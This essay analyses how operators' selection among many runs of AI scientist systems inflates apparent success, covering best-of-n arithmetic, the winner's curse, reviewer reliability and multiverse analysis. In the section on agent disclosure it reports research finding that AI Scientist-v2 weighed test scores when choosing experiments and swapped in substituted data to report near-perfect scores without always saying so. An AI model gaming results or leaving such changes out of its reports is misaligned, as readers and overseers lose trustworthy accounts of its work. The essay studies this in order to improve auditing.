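Developers can document the papers they release in detail without disclosing every result the system produced. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that picks its own question and carries it through to a finished paper. Its developers released five papers with the wording of the final versions unchanged, along with the plans, event logs, reviews and code behind them, so readers can trace how each paper was produced. They also mention development runs, in which the kind of research changed with the one or two sentences that set the research area. Those runs influenced the final setup, so anyone reporting a success rate for the system would have to state whether it includes them. AI reviewers gave the five papers favourable or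 borderline verdicts by workshop standards and placed them below the level of a main conference.

The largest pool of studies comes from an experiment on alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed). More than 40 co-authors reported on the experiment in November 2026. Times Higher Education writes that 936 agents in human-run laboratories published 936 studies over 12 weeks, and that each agent "typically" led one study from literature review to publication. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses.

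It is odd that the number of agents equals the number of studies. If every agent that started had finished exactly one study, none would have failed, which would be remarkable for this kind of software; the older AI Scientist completed 25 papers from 51 ideas. The word "typically" also suggests that some agents led more than one study, in which case others must have led none for the totals to match. A simpler explanation is that the organisers counted only agents that published a study, which would leave the rest out of both totals. This is an inference from news reports, which don't give the number of projects that agents began and dropped. If it is right, the 936 studies include every finished study but not every attempt.

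Readers can examine much of what was released. The Russian news site iXBT reports in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) that the organisers opened an archive of manuscripts, code, data, reviews and messages from 35 laboratories. In a blind comparison of 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints, two AI judges rated the agents' papers higher for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10 against 7.00) but the human ones higher for novelty (7.45 against 7.05). People also had to go through the agents' publications afterwards and select the results that deserved attention, but the papers they passed over remain available to readers who disagree.

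The high scores for rigour need some caution. When reviewers checked serious criticisms by rerunning the code and comparing the data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026). This shows that a paper can read well and still reach the wrong conclusion, but it doesn't mean that half of all 936 studies are wrong, because somebody had already raised an important objection in each of the cases checked. Báo Mới also reports that the laboratories described their own level of human involvement, and that nobody has fully verified those reports. If a laboratory had quietly restarted a failing agent, it would be hard to tell from the archive.

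Even so, the study supports claims about rates, which a set of showcase papers could not. Times Higher Education reports that 20% of the agents' studies introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers. Because this is a rate among published studies, missing abandoned projects would affect it less than they would affect a claim about how often agents finish their projects.

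### The cases side by side

In the table, "at least" marks a figure that counts only what the developer put forward or described.

| Case | Generated | Put forward | Who chose, and how | What the figures leave open | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | At least five papers | Four workshop submissions, three of which passed; later a full-length paper | Autoscience decided what to submit | How many papers Carl wrote; any rule for choosing | Existence |
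| Zochi | At least one paper | One paper, which ACL 2025 accepted | Intology, after people verified the results | Whether other papers failed the checks | Existence |
| Kosmos | At least seven runs | Seven runs; three reports for the accuracy check | The developers, who call the three reports "representative" | How they judged this; how other runs went | Existence for discoveries; a limited rate for the accuracy of statements |
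| OpenAI's mathematics | At least 722 manuscripts | 722 manuscripts | OpenAI decided what to release | How many attempts lie behind them | Existence |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Attempts on 68 problems | Two solved on a fixed budget; five over all attempts | Epoch AI reports the two counts separately | How much effort the five took | Rate for the two; existence for the five |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Five declared runs | Two main papers for expert grading | The team fixed the questions and graders first | The number of early dry runs | Rate, from a tiny sample |
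| *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* | Work on four ideas | One paper, with three failures disclosed | Three ideas failed and one was left | How the developers picked the four ideas | Rate, from a tiny sample |
| The 936-agent study | At least 936 studies | 936 studies | Laboratories set themes and budgets; agents published | Projects that agents dropped; unreported human help | Rate among published studies |

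Success rates tend to be low where readers can see the failures: two in 68, none in two, one in four, and about 2% for the FARS papers that had more than one reviewer. The more impressive results mostly come without a count of failures. Selection could explain some of the difference, but so could the difficulty of the tasks, since answering an open research question or meeting the standard of a top conference is harder than meeting the standard of a workshop. Separating these explanations would require results for the same system on the same tasks, with and without selection. Epoch AI's two counts come closest, because both refer to the same 68 problems.

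## How much does picking the best of n change what a success shows?

With enough runs, almost any operator can find a success to announce. A system that produces an acceptable paper in only 5% of its runs has a 40% chance of producing at least one in ten runs and an 87% chance in forty. A reader who hears of the success but not the number of runs therefore learns very little about how often the system succeeds. The reader learns more about the paper itself, but the rating that led the operator to choose it is probably too high, since overrated papers are more likely to be chosen.

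### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the chance that a single run succeeds, and suppose that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. A run fails with probability 1 − p, so n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With p = 5%, the chance of at least one success is 5% for one run, 40% for ten and 87% for forty. It passes 50% at 14 runs and 95% at 59.

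*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), an analysis of how to spend computing time on repeated attempts, calls this quantity coverage. It measures whether the pool contains a success, not whether anyone can find it. A proof-checking program can find the one valid proof among a thousand invalid ones. An operator with forty research papers has no such program and must either submit them all or guess which ones are good.

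The difference can be large. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, with the results of common ways to pick one answer from many, such as majority vote or scoring each answer with a second model. With enough samples, nearly every problem had a correct answer among them, but the picking methods stopped improving before 100 samples.

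The formula also assumes that every run has the same p. That is doubtful for research papers, because some ideas are much easier to carry out than others.

### Working back from a success to the success rate

A reader usually knows that there was a success and wants to estimate p. If n is unknown, the reader can infer little about p. A system that succeeds in half of its runs has a 50% chance of a success in one run. A system that succeeds in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 runs, and one that succeeds in 0.1% of runs has the same chance in 1,000. The same announcement fits all three about equally well. If the judges were right about the paper, the announcement rules out only a system that never succeeds.

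Cost puts some limit on the size of the pool. A rival developer reported that AI Scientist-v2 costs $6 per run. At that price, a thousand runs would cost $6,000, which a company could easily spend on a publicity campaign. ScientistTwo costs $3,765 per cycle, so a thousand cycles would cost nearly $3.8 million, and a reader could probably rule out a pool that large.

Knowing n helps a great deal, as long as someone judged every paper. If reviewers read forty papers and passed one, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the success rates that fit the result reasonably well) runs from about 0.1% to 13%. If they read three papers drawn at random and passed one, it runs from about 1% to 91%. So even without selection, a result of one in three would leave the success rate highly uncertain.

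One of The AI Scientist's three papers passed, but people had chosen those three from pools of 24, 7 and 6 drafts. How much this selection matters depends on how well they chose. If they did no better than chance, the best estimate of the share of drafts that would have passed is still one in three, with the same wide interval.

Now suppose instead that they could always spot a draft that would pass, if there was one. Then the two rejections imply that all 13 drafts in the smaller pools would have failed, while the success shows only that at least one of the other 24 would have passed. The probability of this outcome is

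[1 − (1 − p)<sup>24</sup>] × (1 − p)<sup>13</sup>

which is highest when p is about 4%. Values from roughly 0.2% to 20% also fit reasonably well. The same three results therefore point to a success rate of 33% or 4%, depending on the skill of the people choosing. They were presumably somewhere between chance and perfection, so the best estimate is probably somewhere between those figures too.

This calculation treats the drafts as independent and gives all three ideas the same p. If many of the drafts were write-ups of the same experiment, they would have tended to pass or fail together. Choosing among them would then have made less difference, and the estimate would move back towards one in three.

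### How far the best candidate stands above the rest

Papers also differ in quality on either side of the acceptance line. Suppose that the quality of a system's papers follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and measure it in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The best of n independent papers will then on average be this far above the mean:

| Number of candidates | 3 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
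|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.16 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

A paper 1.54 standard deviations above the mean is better than about 94% of what the system produces, and one at 2.16 is better than about 98%. The first few extra runs make most of the difference, so an operator can get a very untypical paper without an enormous pool. Going from one run to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, while the next thirty add only 0.62.

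The quality of AI-generated papers probably has a long tail of very bad results without an equally long tail of very good ones. Some runs crash, and others contain an error that ruins the whole experiment. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found this shape when language models rewrote their own instructions, because a few of the rewrites were catastrophic. With this shape, much of the benefit of selection comes from avoiding the very bad papers, and the best paper may be only a little better than an ordinary sound one.

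### The winner's curse

The figures in the table assume that the operator can tell which paper is best. Let ρ be the correlation between a judge's ratings and the papers' true quality, where 0 means the ratings are useless and 1 means they are perfect. If ratings and quality are both normally distributed, a paper rated z standard deviations above average is on average only ρ × z standard deviations above average in quality. Picking the top-rated paper therefore improves quality by ρ times the figure in the table. With ρ = 0.5 and forty candidates, the top-rated paper has an expected rating 2.16 standard deviations above average but an expected quality only 1.08 above.

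The shortfall arises because every rating reflects both the paper's quality and the judge's error. The top-rated paper of forty is usually a good paper that the judge also overrated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the chosen option will on average be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased (neither too high nor too low overall). *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option will on average seem to be worth 0.85. In a 2007 correction to some of their figures, Smith and Winkler repeat that this shortfall shrinks as the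 true differences between the options grow.

The 2.16 is in standard deviations of ratings, while the 1.08 is in standard deviations of quality. When ratings and quality share a unit, such as points on a reviewing form, an even smaller share of the lead is real, because errors make ratings vary more than quality does. That share is ρ<sup>2</sup>, or a quarter if ρ = 0.5. In the older AI Scientist's batch of 25 papers, the average score was 3.4 and the best was 5. If a quarter of that 1.6-point lead was real, the best paper was worth about 3.8.

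Hu and Tang tested this arithmetic on text written by language models. A model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. They also scored every version on 600 questions that weren't used in the choice. When the choice was based on 16 questions, the winner's real lead over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead, depending on the model and task. The normal model predicted this proportion with an average error of about six percentage points, and tended to overestimate it where there were extreme failures. This is good evidence for the mathematics, but it doesn't provide a value of ρ for research papers, which are much harder to score than instructions.

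Picking the top-rated paper is still reasonable. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies companies that test several versions of a product and launch the best, separates the error in the winner's estimate from the loss caused by choosing the wrong option. Someone who only wants the best option cares about the loss, and taking the highest estimate works well for that purpose. The error in the estimate becomes a problem when the operator also quotes it as a measure of how good the option is.

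Testing the chosen result with judges or questions that played no part in the choice avoids this problem. The AI Scientist team did not use the workshop reviewers' scores to choose which three papers to submit, so choosing among drafts did not make those scores overstate the papers' quality. Singling out the best-scoring of the three afterwards did introduce a small winner's curse. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about six percentage points.

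New scores for the chosen paper correct the estimate of its quality, but they don't make it typical of the system's output. If the judge has any skill, the paper picked as the best of forty is better than most of the other 39.

### Runs that start from the same idea

If an idea is dull, all forty runs of it will produce dull papers, and choosing among them can't help. Let r be the correlation in quality between two runs of the same idea. A share r of the variation in quality then comes from the idea, which all the runs have in common, so the operator can select only on the remaining 1 − r. The expected gain from picking the best run is therefore √(1 − r) times what it would be if the runs were independent.

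With r = 0.5, the factor is 0.71, and the best of forty runs is on average 1.53 standard deviations better than a typical run of that idea, about the same gain as from the best of ten independent runs. With r = 0.9, the gain falls to 0.68 standard deviations, less than from the best of three independent runs.

Judging also becomes harder, because the papers differ less while the judge's errors stay the same size. If ρ is 0.5 across papers on all sorts of ideas and r is 0.5, the correlation between ratings and quality drops to about 0.38 among papers from one idea, and the true gain from choosing the best-rated of forty falls from 1.08 to 0.58.

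Sharing ideas between runs can have an even larger effect on the chance of at least one success. If one idea in ten is workable, half the runs of a workable idea succeed, and runs of other ideas never do, the average success rate is 5%. Forty runs, each of a different idea, then have an 87% chance of producing at least one success, but forty runs of a single randomly drawn idea have only a 10% chance. Ten runs of each of four random ideas have a 34% chance.

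A reader who learns only that there were forty runs will therefore tend to overestimate how much they raised the operator's chance of a lucky success. The exception is when a person picked the idea. If someone who knows the field can recognise the workable idea in advance, forty runs of it will almost certainly include a success, and much of the credit belongs to that person.

### The Automated Reviewer as a judge

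The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer is one example of an imperfect judge with published error rates. The best test of it uses conference papers from 2025, which the underlying model cannot have seen in training. In this test, according to the *Nature* version of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the program approved 83% of the papers the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected, for a balanced accuracy of 66%.

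Human reviewers had the same balanced accuracy, but they approved far fewer of the rejected papers (17%) and missed 52% of the accepted ones. Missing good papers matters less to an operator with plenty of candidates, who can always generate more, but approving bad ones matters a lot because most of the pool is bad.

If two of forty papers are good enough, the Automated Reviewer, at its published error rates, would approve about 1.7 of those two and about 20 of the other 38. A paper it approves would therefore have about an 8% chance of being good, compared with 5% for one picked at random. At human reviewers' error rates, the chance would be about 13%.

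*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* works with the same quantities. If a judge approves a good candidate with probability τ and a bad one with probability f, the share of approved candidates that are good is

τp / [τp + f(1 − p)]

The number of runs doesn't appear in this expression. More runs raise the chance that the judge will approve something, but not the chance that an approved paper is good.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit in programming. They had language models write solutions to coding problems until one passed a basic set of tests, and then ran a much more thorough set. Weaker models more often produced solutions that passed the basic tests but failed the thorough ones. With a penalty for faulty solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts were free.

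A success that follows many failures also deserves more doubt. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker passed one of its answers, and had human experts recheck those answers. The more attempts a problem needed, the larger the share of passing answers that were wrong. A large pool can therefore weaken even an existence claim, unless the judge almost never passes a bad paper.

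An operator can do better by ranking the papers by the judge's scores than by taking the first one the judge approves. If the normal model holds, the Automated Reviewer's error rates correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 with the conference's decisions. The following table uses that correlation and defines a good paper as one in the top 5% of the system's output.

| | 1 run | 10 runs | 40 runs |
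|---|---|---|---|
| The pool contains a good paper | 5% | 40% | 87% |
| The top-rated paper is good, if ρ = 0.5 | 5% | 17% | 26% |
| The operator submits the first approved paper, and it is good | 4% | 8% | 8% |

So an operator with forty runs very probably has a good paper among them, but would pick it at most about a quarter of the time. The true ρ could be higher than 0.5, because the conference's decisions are an unreliable guide to quality. It could also be lower, because the test covered human papers of all kinds, and drafts from a single system are likely to be more alike.

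Repeating the automated review doesn't solve the problem. The Automated Reviewer merges five reviews, but the same model writes all of them, so they are likely to miss the same flaws. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes more generally that repeated judgements of one candidate are not independent.

Newer models may be better judges. The developers of CMU Paper Reviewer, an AI reviewing tool, report that expert scientists rated GPT-5.2's reviews as equal to or better than the top-rated human reviewer's on 48.6% of papers. But the comparison measured how useful the criticisms were, and a model could write useful criticisms of forty papers without being able to rank them.

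### Average scores over repeated runs

The AI Scientist's developers have also published average scores, which are the closest available approximation to a measure of its unselected output. In one test, they varied how many versions of an experiment the system could try, and the Automated Reviewer scored the resulting papers. The averages were between 3.2 and 4.0, below a borderline accept by main-conference standards. In another test, they compared language models released at different times and concluded that papers from recent models "approach borderline acceptability" for workshops.

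Nobody selected the best run here, so there is no winner's curse between runs. Averaging partly cancels random errors in the scores, whereas picking the maximum favors scores that errors have raised. Averaging would not cancel leniency that affects every paper, and this program scores papers leniently.

The samples are small. Each average in the first experiment is based on 30 scores, which come from five reviews of each of six papers, and those papers came from three ideas. The experiment on language models used six papers per model for the newer version of the system and three per model for the older one. The averages also include only runs that produced a paper, so crashes don't lower them.

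Selection within each run also remains. Scores rose as the system tried more versions of an experiment, perhaps partly because it had more versions to choose from. Choosing among versions is a legitimate way to improve a paper if the chosen one is better, but the Automated Reviewer scores only the finished manuscript, so its scores can't distinguish a better experiment from one that got good results by chance.

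For comparison, the developers gave their successful workshop paper 4 out of 10 by main-conference standards, which is at the top of the range of average scores. People gave that score and a program gave the others, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, there is no sign in them that the chosen paper was far better than the system's usual work.

### How far human reviewers agree

Human reviewers, whose acceptance operators often treat as the final test, are imperfect judges too. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment mentioned earlier, two committees judged each paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, found that the committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, against 35% if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.59. Cortes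 and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found a correlation of 0.55 for the 2014 experiment, and estimated that about half the variation in a reviewer's scores reflected opinions that other reviewers did not share.

If quality means whatever the two committees' scores have in common, one committee's scores correlate with quality at the square root of these figures, or about 0.75. By this measure, a committee is a considerably better judge than one with ρ = 0.5. Even so, papers that score well above the mean with one committee lose around 40% of that lead, on average, when another committee reads them.

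At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had about a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. If an operator submitted ten papers, each with that chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would be 80%. The probability would likely be lower for a weak AI system, because the rejected NeurIPS papers included many that were nearly accepted. But ten submissions could still produce an acceptance even if most committees would reject every one of the papers.

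Agreement was worst for the papers that the committees liked most. Only about 3% of the papers earned a recommendation for a talk or a special mention. One committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, and they agreed on three. If the correlation of 0.59 had held equally at the top of the range, they should have agreed on about seven. These numbers are small, and the committees also considered which papers would interest a wide audience, but Cortes and Lawrence found something similar. Review scores had no detectable relation to later citations among the papers accepted in 2014, but they did among the rejected papers. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

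A single value of ρ does not capture this difference. If judges of AI-generated papers behave the same way, selection will reliably remove the worst drafts, but picking the best draft from a large pool will gain less than the formula predicts.

Operators are somewhat like authors, and Beygelzimer and colleagues have some evidence on how well authors judge their own work. When an author had one paper accepted and another rejected, the author had ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. In the normal model, a judge with ρ = 0.5 orders two random papers correctly two times in three, so 0.5 seems a fair guess for people choosing among their own system's papers. Authors also greatly overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance, with a median estimate of about 70% in a year when the conference accepted about 26%.

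## Why can an honest and complete report by the agent not reveal the selection?

A reader who wants to correct for selection needs to know about the pool, and the obvious place to look is the paper. If the agent, meaning the program that carries out a run, truthfully reported everything it did, its report would reveal most within-run selection. The report would not reveal between-run selection, because an agent can report only on its own run, and the operator chooses among runs after the agents have written their reports.

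### What an agent can disclose

An agent could list every experiment it ran, every result, and its reason for choosing one of them for the paper. Luo and colleagues, who found that AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory favour high test scores, also measured how strongly those scores affect this choice. For each system, they took 20 research projects and picked five candidate experiments from each, so that the five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores.

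Then they made a second version of each set with the test scores inverted, so the candidate that was best on training and validation had the worst test score, and the worst candidate had the best. Each system's selection step chose from both versions ten times per project, for 200 trials per version. A step that ignored test scores would have made the same choices in both.

| System and test scores | Picked the best on training and validation | Picked the worst on training and validation |
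|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2, original scores | 82% | 0% |
| AI Scientist-v2, inverted scores | 31.5% | 49% |
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, inverted scores | 43.5% | 10% |

AI Scientist-v2 went from never picking the worst candidate to picking it 49% of the time. The effect was weaker in Agent Laboratory, possibly because that system scores candidates one at a time, whereas AI Scientist-v2 compares all five together and a high test score stands out. The 49% figure shows how heavily AI Scientist-v2 weighs test scores when they conflict with the rest of the evidence. It is not an estimate of how often the system chooses badly in ordinary use, because real experiments rarely have scores this contradictory.

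A complete report of such a run would state that the system compared five candidates and could see their test scores, so a reader could discount the result. But current systems sometimes leave out much simpler facts. In another test, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so that even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. AI Scientist-v2 reported scores of 97% or more in four of 20 runs. In all four, it had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it generated, and it did not always mention this in the finished papers.

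The logs did contain it, however, so Luo and colleagues ran a second experiment to test how much logs help an auditor. For each type of fault, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audited 200 projects, half of which had the fault. With only the paper, it was right about within-run selection 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 70% of the time. It found more of the real cases (67%, up from 32%), while false alarms hardly changed (27%, up from 25%).

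At 70% accuracy, more than a quarter of the auditor's accusations would be wrong if half of all papers had the fault. Newer models would probably do better, and the experiment shows that the logs contain evidence of the fault. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

An operator who picked one run out of forty could fully comply with that rule. The log of the chosen run would show every experiment the agent tried, and the auditor could examine them all. The other 39 runs have their own logs, which the operator wouldn't have to provide unless the journal counts those runs as part of the same research.

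### Where the choice happens

The problem would remain even if the agent were perfectly honest and the auditor never made a mistake:

1. An agent writes its report from what happened in its own run.
2. The operator or an orchestrator compares all the runs and picks one, after the agents have finished writing.
3. The text of a given report would therefore be the same, word for word, whether the operator launched that run alone or with 999 others, and whether the operator then published it or deleted it.
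4. So a reader can't learn from the text which of these happened.

Readers can't detect the selection from the logs, the code or the data either. Even if ten reports are all true and complete, the one the operator publishes can still mislead readers about what the ten runs found.

Step 4 needs a small qualification. Because people choose which reports to make public, a remarkably strong public result is somewhat more likely to have come from a large pool. A reader who knew what the system usually produces could use this as a clue, but that reader would already know a good deal about the pool. A very good system could also produce the same result in a single run.

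A scientist who repeats an experiment ten times remembers the first nine when she writes up the tenth, so an honest and complete report from her would include them. An agent, however, usually starts each run with no record of the others, so it can't report them. The operator knows about all the runs but may not have written any of the paper.

Human science has the same problem on a larger scale. If twenty laboratories independently test a treatment that doesn't work, one of them may get a positive result by luck and publish it. Its report would be honest, and it could not have mentioned the other nineteen studies because the laboratory didn't know about them. With an AI scientist system, however, one operator may have all twenty studies on their computer and therefore know about them.

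### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Statisticians have worked out in detail what complete reporting means within one study. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) points out that researchers can often prepare the same raw data in several reasonable ways. They have to decide which participants to exclude, how to transform the measurements and how to sort answers into categories. With three options for the first decision, two for the second and four for the third, the same raw data give 24 data sets and 24 results.

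In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs and reports all 24 analyses. Steegen and colleagues use data on fertility, religiosity and political attitudes to show that a single data set can give a misleading picture. If the effect appears in three of the analyses, readers will see that it depends on choices the researcher could easily have made differently.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, propose a closely related method. A specification is one complete set of choices about how to analyse the data. The researcher first lists the specifications that are justified by theory, statistically valid and not redundant. The researcher then plots all their results as a curve, usually from the smallest estimate to the largest, and tests whether the results as a whole are stronger than one would expect if there were no effect. *Specification Curve Analysis*, an entry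 in FORRT's glossary of open science, explains that this formal test and the style of graph are the main differences from a multiverse analysis.

Both methods suit AI scientist systems well, because running 24 analyses is little harder for a program than running one. They would also fix much of the problem that Luo and colleagues found, because an agent that reports every candidate experiment can't hide the weak ones, even if it favors others.

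Somebody still has to decide which analyses count as reasonable. In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, Short et al. (2026) observe that such choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. A researcher who wants a certain answer could add analyses that favour it or leave out some that don't. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes asking many researchers, rather than one, for the list of analyses. An operator could get an agent's list the same way, or fix the list before the run.

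Even a perfect list covers only the different ways of analysing one body of data, and another run may have collected different data.

### Ten runs of an effect that doesn't exist

Suppose that an operator wants to show that a new teaching program improves test results, and that in reality it makes no difference. Ten agents each collect fresh data, and each reports all 24 reasonable analyses. The estimate from run i under analysis j is then

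estimate<sub>ij</sub> = true effect + u<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>ij</sub>

The true effect is zero. The term u<sub>i</sub> is the luck of run i, which all 24 analyses in the run share. For instance, the run may have happened to recruit stronger pupils for the group that used the program. The term v<sub>ij</sub> is the difference that analysis j makes in run i.

If u is much larger than v, luck moves a run's whole curve up or down. Nearly all 24 estimates are below zero in an unlucky run, while nearly all are above zero and statistically significant in a very lucky one.

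By the usual standard, a single run of an effect that doesn't exist has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly positive. The chance that at least one of ten runs does so is

1 − 0.975<sup>10</sup> ≈ 22%

With forty runs, the chance of at least one lucky run is 64%. The operator publishes the lucky run, and its paper passes every check a multiverse analysis offers. The paper reports all 24 analyses, they agree with each other, and a reader who repeats them will get the same answers.

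The full curve may even make the false result more convincing. All 24 analyses use the same pupils, so a chance pattern in that sample can affect every one of them, yet readers could easily count their agreement as 24 separate pieces of evidence. The agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend on how the agent analysed the data. The result did not appear in the nine unpublished runs, which used other pupils.

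A reader who had all ten reports would see no sign of an effect. Suppose the lucky run's estimate is 2.2 standard errors above zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one run) and the other nine average zero. The average of all ten is then 0.22, with a standard error of about 0.32. A reader who knew only that there had been ten runs could at least use a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of a false positive at 2.5%, the best of ten runs would have to be about 2.8 standard errors above zero, instead of the usual 1.96.

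The example depends on each run having fresh data. If all ten agents analysed the same data set and reported the same complete list of analyses, they would produce ten identical curves, and the operator would gain nothing by choosing among them. Real machine learning runs tend to fall between these two cases. They may share a standard data set but differ in their code and in the random numbers, or seeds, that start the training. An agent can repeat its own experiment with several seeds to show some of the variation due to chance, but its list of analyses won't include a different program that another agent happened to write.

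### Could the report cover the other runs?

An operator could give each agent access to the others' results. The last agent to finish could then write an honest account of all ten runs as a single study. This is a good way to work because it turns between-run selection into within-run selection, which readers can detect from the logs.

An agent can report only the runs in the folder that the operator hands over. If three runs are missing, the agent has no way to notice. The operator could also repeat a whole ten-run study five times and publish the best of the five honest reports. And when agents work in parallel, the first to finish can't report results that the others haven't produced yet.

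An orchestrator could report more about the selection than any single agent, because it launches the runs, receives all the results and chooses among them. Its log could record how many papers it compared, how it scored them and which it forwarded. In the invented company with the mislabelled photographs, the orchestrator could truthfully report that it ranked 34 papers and kept five, and that six runs crashed.

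The agent's report covers only its own choices, and someone else can always choose again among the outputs it returns. If it returned five, it could not report that the researcher then submitted two of them, or that the press office announced one. It also would have no record of whether the researcher had already started it three times and thrown away the first two batches.

A simpler idea is to include a warning in every paper that it may be the best of several runs. The warning would be true and might stop some readers from assuming that one good paper is typical. But it would be the same whether the paper came from a single run or was the best of a thousand. In the teaching program example, readers need to know whether the chance of a false positive was 2.5% or 22%, and they couldn't work that out from the warning.

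A numbered label would be more useful. The program that launches the runs could label each one before it starts, for instance as "run 7 of 10", and the agent could copy the label into its paper. The agent would then be repeating the operator's claim, so the operator would have to vouch for it, and readers would still need some assurance that there was no second batch.

### The Bayesian objection

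Some statisticians would question whether readers need this information. Before seeing the data, a Bayesian analyst sets a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value of an unknown quantity is. The analyst then uses the data to update the prior to a posterior distribution. In 1994, the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that the posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same for a given quantity whether the analyst decided to study that quantity beforehand or picked it after seeing the results.

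Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, quotes this argument and illustrates it with a simulation. In each round, ten drugs have true effects drawn from a known bell curve, and a trial measures each effect with a lot of error. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 rounds and the drug with the highest measurement in another 500. In this setup, the best estimate of a drug's true effect is one fifth of its measured effect. The simulation gave fractions of 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the selected ones.

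The selected drugs had higher measurements, but a drug with a given measurement had the same expected true effect whether Senn had picked it at random or because it came top. The analyst had already allowed for the winner's curse by shrinking every measurement to a fifth. The calculation of a top-rated paper's true quality worked the same way, multiplying the paper's rating by ρ whatever the size of the pool.

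If this always held, a complete report of one run would be enough. A reader with a sensible prior would shrink the reported effect by the right amount and wouldn't need to know about the other nine runs.

It holds because the simulation assumes that the analyst knows exactly how the true effects of drugs are distributed, and that each drug's effect is independent of the others. The nine other drugs then carry no information about the tenth. Senn also considers drugs from one chemical family, whose true effects have something unknown in common. In that case the other results do affect the estimate.

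Senn's formula also covers the extreme case in which all ten true effects are the same, as when ten runs test one hypothesis. In his numerical example, the highest measurement is 3, the others average 1, and the prior is centred on zero. An analyst who sees only the highest measurement would estimate a true effect of 2, whereas one who sees all ten measurements would estimate 1.14.

Dawid's argument still holds. Once the analyst has all ten results, it makes no difference that the 3 was the highest. But the reader of a selected report doesn't have all ten. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) explains that selection bias can affect someone who uses only the selected result, but not someone who uses all the data. A complete report by one agent contains all the data from its run, which is only part of the data that Dawid's argument requires.

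Statisticians still disagree about how to handle selection in general. Dawid himself blamed the odd results on convenient priors and, according to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), saw no fault in Bayesian updating. Harville's *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection* (2022) questions the conventional view and considers an alternative that adjusts for selection. Larger samples may not settle the matter. With plenty of data, Bayesian methods normally give similar answers to frequentist methods, which judge a procedure by how often it errs in repeated use, but *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference* (2023) shows that this agreement can break down under selection.

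### Several runs on one hypothesis

Whether unpublished runs matter for judging a paper's claim depends largely on whether they tested the same claim. In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines describes two ways a selected result can arise. In the first, the true value stays fixed and someone keeps drawing new data until the result passes. In the second, each new set of data comes with a new true value. An operator who reruns one idea with different seeds until it works is doing the first, and one who tries a new idea each time is doing the second.

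Mandel and Rinott (2007), in *On statistical inference under selection bias*, calculate how much the two can differ. In one reading of their example, a company gives a drug to 20 patients per trial and reports a trial only if at most one patient has a bad reaction. Readers initially consider every possible reaction rate equally likely. They then see a report with one bad reaction, but don't know how many trials went unreported.

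If each trial tested a different dose with its own reaction rate, readers can ignore the selection and should conclude with 95% probability that the rate is between 1% and 24%. If the company repeated one dose until a trial passed, the 95% interval is 6% to 98%. The report is identical in both cases and may be honest, but in the second case readers learn almost nothing from it about whether the drug is safe, because a company that keeps trying will eventually get a good trial even from a dangerous dose.

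Doing this with patients would be slow and expensive, because at a true reaction rate of 25%, a trial would pass only about once in 41 attempts. But 41 runs of AI Scientist-v2 would cost about $250 at the price its rival reported.

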